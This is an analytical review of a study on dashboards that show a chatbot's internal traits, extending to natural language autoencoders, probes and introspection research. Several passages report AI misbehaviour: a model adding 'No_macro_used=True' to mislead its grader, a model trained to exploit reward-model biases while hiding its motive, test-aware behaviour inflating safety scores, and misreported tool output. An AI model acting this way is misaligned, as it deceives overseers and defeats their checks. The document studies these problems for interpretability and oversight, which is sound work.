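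Medical researchers call a closely related problem *incorporation bias*. It arises when a test forms part of the standard used to judge it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the test look more accurate than it is. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the "correct" answers came from people reading the same image as the AI, or their source was unclear. One commercial system found 92.3% of lesions by such a standard, but only 47.9% when the standard was a separate three-dimensional scan. The trait scores may be much more accurate than that, but the MIT experiments have no equivalent of the separate scan to check them against.

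Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy the answer from the display, because they had to judge the whole conversation by combining many readings over time. This fairly answers the charge that the task was trivial, since the updated display never showed the average and users who watched it had to keep track of several traits. But the average still comes from the display's own readings. The result is therefore good evidence that people can follow such a display and remember what it showed, which a dashboard needs, but not that they understood the chatbot better.

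In the first conversation, nobody had a display. Between reading the system prompt and finishing ten minutes of conversation, participants' average error rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues take this to mean that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. Another explanation is that the scores may be a poor guide to what was in the replies. Participants knew more about the replies after reading them, yet their ratings agreed less with the scores.

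The same doubt applies to the claim about overconfidence. People who grew more confident without a display were overconfident only if their judgements were poor, and the evidence for that is how far those judgements were from the scores.

It matters which explanation is right because a display that people follow can also mislead them. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could lower the displayed sycophancy to make its chatbot seem more reliable, and their results suggest that this might well work.

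### A kind chatbot with a negative empathy score

One participant, P224, asked the role-playing character for advice about making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. They found the character "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy, but its empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. P224 had seen the display and chose to ignore it, saying they could judge the replies for themselves. Karny and colleagues present this as a case of poor calibration, but note that the replies read as supportive on the surface.

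The study's general argument is that a model may have "decided" to flatter a user before the flattery shows in its text. That could happen with sycophancy, since a reader who doesn't know the facts can't tell when a chatbot has given in to the user. The argument is less convincing for empathy. If a chatbot's replies are consistently kind, there is reason to call it unempathetic only if some other behaviour reveals the difference, and the study doesn't identify any.

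One reason the score could be wrong is that 0 need not be neutral. In the earlier example, the positive examples average $(2.5, 1)$ and the negative ones average $(0.5, 0)$, so the mean difference is $(2,1)$. The formula gives the positive average a score of 1.2 and the negative average a score of 0.2, so both would count as having the trait. With other activations, both averages could have negative scores. The rescaling stretches the scores on each side of 0 but doesn't move 0, which is where the chart's label switches from "unempathetic" to "empathetic".

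The score may also depend on the kind of question. One of the system prompts for the unempathetic side told Llama to be detached and to focus only on facts. A request for practical advice might push activations in that direction, however warm the reply is. Other participants' conversations fit this explanation. One person's empathy score averaged −0.46 over nine questions about politics and retirement savings, and another's fell to −0.65 when they asked about a retirement account.

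*Where is the Mind?* gives another reason to suspect that a score taken from the user's message depends heavily on the message. In a test on one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin kept the model close to its usual assistant character while it wrote its replies. This changed the readings on the model's own tokens but hardly affected those on the user's tokens. The test used the Assistant Axis rather than these six traits, and the last token before a reply may behave differently from the rest.

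The person who asked about the retirement account, P146, did agree with the scores without seeing them. They had only the fixed chart, which showed slight empathy throughout, but they described the chatbot as "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy −0.7. The scores hidden from them were also negative. Such independent agreement would support the display if it were common. The ratings of the 81 people without any display could show how common it is, but an average error of 0.6 or 0.7 doesn't show whether their ratings rose and fell with the scores.

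### How far the validation goes

Karny and colleagues checked the scores before the experiment. For each trait, Claude wrote ten system prompts at each of ten levels, from the extreme opposite of the trait to its extreme form. The researchers combined each prompt with 20 questions and compared the resulting scores with the intended levels. The levels explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores for each of the six traits. Three people, one of them an author, then rated 60 of the system prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by an average of about one point out of ten.

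The check shows that the scores respond to how strongly the instructions ask for a trait. But people rated the instructions, not the chatbot's replies, so the check doesn't show that the scores track behaviour. A direction that responded only to the instruction "be very empathetic" would pass. This is realistic, because Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions largely determined what their deception probes detected. The check also differs from the experiment, where the system prompt stayed the same throughout each conversation and the scores changed because of what users wrote.

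A second check did involve users' messages. Claude wrote messages designed to bring out each trait or its opposite, and the researchers measured how much the score changed in simulated conversations.

| Trait and opposite | Towards trait, assistant | Towards trait, role-play | Towards opposite, assistant | Towards opposite, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic, unempathetic | +0.66 | +0.69 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
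| Robotic, human-like | +0.46 | +0.60 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Sophisticated, simplistic | +0.39 | +0.34 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Romantic, platonic | +0.37 | +0.29 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Toxic, respectful | +0.24 | +0.26 | −0.28 | −0.27 |
| Sycophantic, honest | +0.06 | +0.14 | −0.23 | −0.14 |

All the changes are in the intended direction, but messages designed to make the chatbot sycophantic moved its score by only 0.06 or 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama's replies may not have become much more sycophantic, or they may have done so without the score reflecting it. The check can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't include ratings of the replies, which is a serious gap for a display meant to warn people about sycophancy.

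Sycophancy may also be too varied for one gauge to measure. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, the same three researchers studied the model behind the display and distinguished giving in on facts from giving in on opinions. Probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92 on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on, but only 0.61 and 0.70 on the other kind. A probe trained on both reached 0.92 on each, so a single gauge could cover both if it were trained on examples of both. Flattery may need a separate gauge, because *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that the direction for sycophantic praise is nearly perpendicular to the one for sycophantic agreement.

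A mean difference can also capture something broader than sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, the steering vector also reduced agreement with correct statements, so it seems to have represented disagreement in general. A gauge based on such a vector could label a chatbot "honest" merely because the chatbot was contradicting the user.

### An experiment with an independent standard

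To find out whether the display helps people judge behaviour, researchers need to measure the behaviour without using the scores. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) show how to do this for one kind of sycophancy in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They asked two small models trivia questions and then challenged the answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" When the first answer was right, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B did so 43.1% of the time.

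Aamir and Bin Adil also tried to predict these switches with a mean difference, reading the activation just before the second answer, as the MIT display does. On new questions, the AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, hardly better than guessing. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had objected. These models are much smaller than the one behind the display, and the direction came from different examples, so the display's sycophancy score may do better. But the result shows that a method can detect pressure from the user in a model's activations and still fail to predict whether the model will give in.

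The first stage of a better study would test the scores alone. Several people who can't see the scores would rate the replies in ordinary conversations, and the researchers would check whether the scores predict those ratings from turn to turn. For factual sycophancy, they could record whether the chatbot abandons correct answers. They would have to read its final answer, because a search for the correct word "Mars" would wrongly count "it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct. This kind of search made Aamir and Bin Adil's models look 18 to 24 percentage points less likely to give in.

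In the second stage, researchers would randomly assign people to see no display, the real display, or a sham display with scores from somebody else's conversation. They would then compare everyone's ratings with the independent ones. If people adopt the scores they see, both displays will move their ratings towards those scores, and the real display will make the ratings more accurate only if its scores are right. Another group could see ratings that a different language model produced from the text, to test whether reading the activations adds anything.

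Karny and colleagues expect the display to be most useful for tendencies that haven't yet appeared in the text. Ratings of the text would miss these, so participants should also predict what the chatbot will do next. After the conversation, the researchers could ask the chatbot a factual question, object to its correct answer and record whether it gives in. They should vary the objection, since "Are you sure?" worked best on Aamir and Bin Adil's Qwen model and an emotional appeal on their Llama model.

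The researchers should publish their main hypotheses and analysis in advance, as Karny and colleagues recommend for future replications. They would also need more participants. An experiment needs about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations between two groups. The effect on accuracy could easily be smaller than the effect on agreement with the display, and detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take nearly 400 people per group.

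## Can a few readable dimensions be enough?

Even a display that passed these tests would show only a handful of the many quantities that a chatbot represents. Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a handful may be enough. For example, a driver who can't explain how an engine works can still use a fuel gauge to decide whether to stop for petrol. The gauge only has to be accurate and measure something that matters to that decision.

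The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose it misjudges how much the user knows about a subject in a share $\pi$ of conversations. Each uncorrected mistake costs the user $L$ minutes. Asking the chatbot to try again at the right level costs $c$ minutes and always solves the problem. A gauge shows a mistake in a share $t$ of the conversations that contain one, and in a share $f$ of those that don't. A user who acts only when the gauge shows a mistake loses, on average,

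$$c\,\big[\pi t + (1-\pi) f\big] + L\,\pi\,(1-t)$$

minutes per conversation. Nothing in this formula depends on how much of the chatbot's remaining computation anyone understands.

The value of a gauge depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose a conversation has a 10% chance of containing a mistake ($\pi = 0.1$), a missed mistake wastes 20 minutes ($L = 20$), and asking again takes 1 minute ($c = 1$). Without a gauge, a user loses an average of 2 minutes per conversation by never asking again, or 1 minute by always asking. A gauge that catches 80% of mistakes ($t = 0.8$) and gives a false alarm in 10% of conversations without one ($f = 0.1$) reduces the loss to 0.57 minutes. If it catches 40% of mistakes with the same false alarm rate, the loss is 1.33 minutes, and the user would do better to ignore it and ask again every time.

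### What makes a fuel gauge work

A fuel gauge is useful because it measures a well-defined quantity, manufacturers can test it on tanks that contain a measured amount of fuel, and it shows when the driver is about to run out, which is the failure that worries them. Whether a similar gauge for a chatbot meets these conditions depends on what people want to use it for.

A few readable dimensions can be enough when a user wants to spot a chatbot's wrong guess about them. Users know their own age and education, so they can check what the gauges show. If the chatbot takes an adult for a child, an age gauge should show it. Designers can test a gauge by changing its setting and checking whether the replies change. A wrong reading does little harm, since the user can ignore it.

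Noticing a drift in tone is harder. If a chatbot gradually becomes more flattering during a long conversation, the user only needs to know whether its flattery has changed since the start, even though flattery is a vaguer quantity than fuel. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that a sudden shift in some part of the model may itself be a reason to alert the user. But such an alert would miss a reading that rises by 0.02 per reply, or 0.6 over 30 replies, so the display should also compare each reading with the first few. A change of subject can also change the reading, as it often did with the Assistant Axis. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of language models, announced a "Drift Calibrator" for this problem in October, made with the MIT Media Lab.

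A company might also want to certify that its model has no hidden aim, but this use meets none of the three conditions. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a hidden aim. They can test a gauge on models that they have deliberately given a hidden aim, but a model that acquired one by accident may represent it differently. The aim may also involve a concept that no gauge covers. A single reading that survives checking can show that a model has a hidden aim, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible aim.

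Chatbots also differ from cars in that nobody understands them as well as engineers understand engines. Drivers can do without that understanding because engineers have it, and engineers knew that fuel was worth measuring. Viégas and Wattenberg point out in their lecture, drawing on the history of railways, that people have built powerful technology before without completely understanding it. Steering experiments can also partly substitute for an engineer's knowledge, since they can show that a quantity affects a chatbot's replies before anyone knows how, but they can't show that designers have found all the quantities that matter.

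### Choosing the gauges

Viégas and Wattenberg expect that choosing which features to display will be the most important decision in designing a dashboard, and they think only extensive experiments will settle it. As a guide, they borrow an old saying about what to ask before speaking: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?" A programming assistant might display the coding style it has inferred, and a tool for composers might display the genre it is working in.

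The sufficiency argument suggests a stricter rule, under which designers would show a reading only where it could change what the user does. An accurate gauge of socioeconomic status may help someone planning a holiday, but not someone who wants help with an integral. Designers could show the gauge only when the chatbot's answer is likely to depend on the user's status. Google's "Why This Ad" feature is stricter still, because people must ask before they get a rough explanation of why they see an advertisement.

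Adding more gauges makes a display more complete but also produces more false alarms, which add up across gauges just as they do across repeated checks.

### When every gauge looks normal

A low reading on a deception probe can mean that the model isn't deceiving anyone or that the probe has failed. Cars deal with a simple version of this problem by briefly lighting every warning lamp when the engine starts. A company could likewise run stored examples of deception through its model every day and check that the probe responds. This would catch a probe that stopped working after an update, but not one that has never worked on a kind of deception missing from the examples. Probes have often failed on kinds of deception they weren't trained on.

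How much a normal reading should reassure anyone depends on how many problems the gauge catches. Let $\pi$ now be the share of models with a hidden aim, $t$ the share of those that a set of gauges would expose, and $f$ the share of innocent models that would set off an alarm. Then

$$\Pr(\text{hidden aim} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-t)}{\pi(1-t) + (1-\pi)(1-f)} .$$

In the summary of a 2025 interview by Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as researchers also use other techniques. If a hidden aim showed itself through one concept at one moment, such tools would catch it 81% of the time. With $\pi = 0.1$ and $f = 0.01$, the absence of an alarm would lower the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 2%, which is valuable but doesn't prove that the model has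 no hidden aim. If the aim involves something that no gauge covers, $t$ is no higher than $f$, and the chance stays at 10%.

Users may trust the whole system because one gauge looks normal. Drivers rarely make this mistake, because they know that a full tank is no evidence that the brakes work, but a gauge labelled "honesty" encourages it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. "Gives up correct answers under pressure" is a clumsier label than "honesty", but it describes what the designer tested. Narrow labels may not be enough, since in the first MIT experiment people who saw the chart ended up trusting their chatbots more, although the chatbots were no better.

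A model might also come to produce misleading readings, a possibility that Viégas and Wattenberg raise and leave for further research.

### A guess that nobody had thought to measure

The most basic objection is that a display covers only concepts that somebody thought to probe. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model represented the user's first language as "really" Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model represented "Russian" before it reached that word, and it still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

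This was a wrong guess about the user, the kind of error a dashboard should reveal. But none of TalkTuner's four gauges would have shown it, and few designers would have thought to add a gauge for a secret native language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it with a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes activations in ordinary sentences without a list of concepts. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error,

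$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The usual score compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2} .$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. A description scores well if it contains whatever the reconstructor needs, so nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for.

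This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Two copies of the same model could in principle develop a private code. To start them off in plain language, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

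They also tested whether the model used what the descriptions contained. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then rebuilt an activation from each version and steered Claude with the difference between the two. About half the time, Claude then used a rhyme that fit the edited description, usually "mouse" or "house".

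In another test, the instructions promised Claude a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because steering towards "penalty" doesn't directly favour any number. However, Claude's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

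### What the descriptions found in audits

The Russian replies came from a fault in the training data. The descriptions led researchers to suspect this, and they found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. The model had apparently learned to look for subtle signs of a user's native language.

The descriptions also suggested that Claude often suspects a test without saying so. In a version of the blackmail test from the emotion experiments, Claude chose not to blackmail and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions contained signs of such suspicion in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.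 The signs became more common when researchers steered Claude towards believing it was being tested, and generally less common when they made the test more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust the method for comparing tests, but not for measuring how strongly Claude suspects any one of them.

In another experiment, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned 52 supposed biases of the system that scores its answers in training. It exploited them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and concealed that it was doing so. The auditor succeeded if it discovered the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

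This is real progress on the hardest use of partial transparency, but it is far from enough to certify that a model has no hidden motive. If 10% of models have a hidden motive and an audit finds 15% of those, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden motive only to about 9%. Ten independent audits would find 80% of the models with hidden motives, but repeated audits with the same tool are not independent. The researchers read the activations at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the relevant concept. When they trained the system on a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned the individual biases but never the motive that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

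### How descriptions can mislead

A natural language autoencoder can describe things that aren't there. For the rabbit couplet, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean history, for example, the description got the theme right but named a historical source that the text didn't mention. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. Readers can check claims about what a conversation contains against the conversation itself, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects in the same way.

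The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might also draw conclusions that the original model never drew. A linear probe is too simple to do this. But a probe can only answer the question it was built for, and a leading question can also cause errors. When the researchers trained similar systems to answer questions about an activation, rewording a question changed their scores by up to 10%, and the systems confidently made up answers. An unprompted description of the user as Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to "Is the user Russian?"

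Descriptions can also miss what is there. In the blackmail test, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each reply and found suspicion less often in the descriptions than in Claude's written reasoning, because most of the sampled tokens came from other parts of a long text. Describing every token's activation is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens, since each description takes hundreds of tokens.

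Developers can therefore read descriptions of a few strange conversations to find out what to measure, then train a probe to measure it in every conversation with little compute. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team draws a similar lesson from its work on sparse autoencoders. The team says that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

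### Asking the model

An easier way to find out what a chatbot represents is to ask it, but a language model can produce a plausible answer without drawing on its internal state. If a user has mentioned a dress, the chatbot can guess that its reading of the user's gender is "female", as anyone else could from the same text.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by steering, adding the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed anything unusual. The text contains no clue to the added concept, so a model that names it must be getting the information from its activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes name the concept and generally did best among the models tested, but Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

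A denial is even weaker evidence than a positive report. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which detected only 0.3% of the added concepts. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, the model detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The logit lens showed signs of detection in the residual stream even under the ordinary prompt, but they faded in the last layers. The model was still poor at saying which concept it had detected. Its answers provided 1.05 bits of information, out of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly.

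In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of such experiments, repeated them on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The most promising candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't examine in this way. Shiller therefore thinks it is up to the companies to show that their models are different.

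For a dashboard, asking the model is worthwhile only if it works better than the alternatives. Song, Lederman and colleagues make a similar comparison in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, where a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words, and found that models can seem to introspect while failing this test. The chatbot behind TalkTuner would also have failed, since it usually declined to guess the user's gender when asked directly, while a probe could read it with little computation.

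Models may also be unable to report most of what they compute. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and much more automatic processing. If a gradual change in tone is part of the automatic processing, asking Claude about it won't reveal it. The same limit may apply to natural language autoencoders, since they also depend on what a language model can put into words.

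### Reading the model's reasoning

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who can see this text can read it without special tools. The reasoning isn't limited to a list of concepts, and in the blackmail test it revealed more suspicion than the sampled descriptions did. This makes it a sensible place to look for a wrong guess about the user or an odd interpretation of a request.

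A model's written reasoning is incomplete in ways that matter for finding hidden aims. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without using macros (shortcuts for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader, but nothing the model wrote did. Newer models also put less of their reasoning into words. A monitor can look for such gaps by comparing the activations with the written reasoning. If the activations suggest that the model expects to be graded and the reasoning doesn't mention it, a person should review the case.

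### How much understanding to aim for

Some researchers think partial understanding is the right goal rather than a second best. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they argue that if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. They recommend starting from high-level properties, as Zou and colleagues did with representation engineering, and say that mechanistic work has produced almost nothing useful.

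Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument also creates a problem for dashboards. They warn that any short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A dashboard with six readings leaves out even more than a paragraph does. Their argument against complete explanation therefore supports looking at the right level, but it doesn't show that a few readings at that level will cover the dangerous cases.

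The claim that mechanistic work has produced almost nothing is also too strong now. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, Claude had to solve a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 as if the tool had returned it, and descriptions of its activations at that point referred to deception. The researchers then used an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. It showed that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and that its own answer had influenced the report more than the tool's had. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A deception gauge might well have given a high reading in this case, but the researchers needed some knowledge of the mechanism to work out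 whether Claude had planned to deceive.

Other purposes also require an explanation of *why* a model gave an answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions decisions that the law requires to be explainable, and scientific models that predict patterns in DNA and proteins without helping biologists understand them. Someone refused a loan learns little from a probe that shows "low socioeconomic status", because what the probe detected may not have affected the decision. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to Google DeepMind's change of direction, describes the pursuit of full understanding as a slow bet, made in the hope of benefits that nobody can specify in advance.

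Researchers who use the term "mechanistic explanation" strictly don't apply it to probe readings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to be causal and falsifiable, and to describe a mechanism. Barez and colleagues, in their survey, classify probing separately from mechanistic methods. The distinction is partly about terminology, but a designer who presents a probe reading as an explanation of the chatbot's behaviour claims more than a probe can show.

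The two camps are less opposed than they seem from their arguments. Wattenberg also co-wrote a joint agenda for mechanistic research, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). No one has shown that full understanding is impossible. Africa suggests in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) that if Cammarata is right and most neurons have one main function, understanding a whole network may be far more practical than researchers assumed, but calls the most optimistic version of this highly speculative.

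Google DeepMind's team calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and lists several obstacles to it, including self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. The team wants to judge reverse engineering, like any other method, by whether it helps with a concrete task, but warns that a task can be a bad stand-in for the real goal. A lie detector that recognises only thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically.

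*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also cites the team's main example of useful partial knowledge, which comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test to discover that its perfect score was misleading. However, they couldn't conclude that 8% was the true rate, because the vector had only partly removed the awareness.
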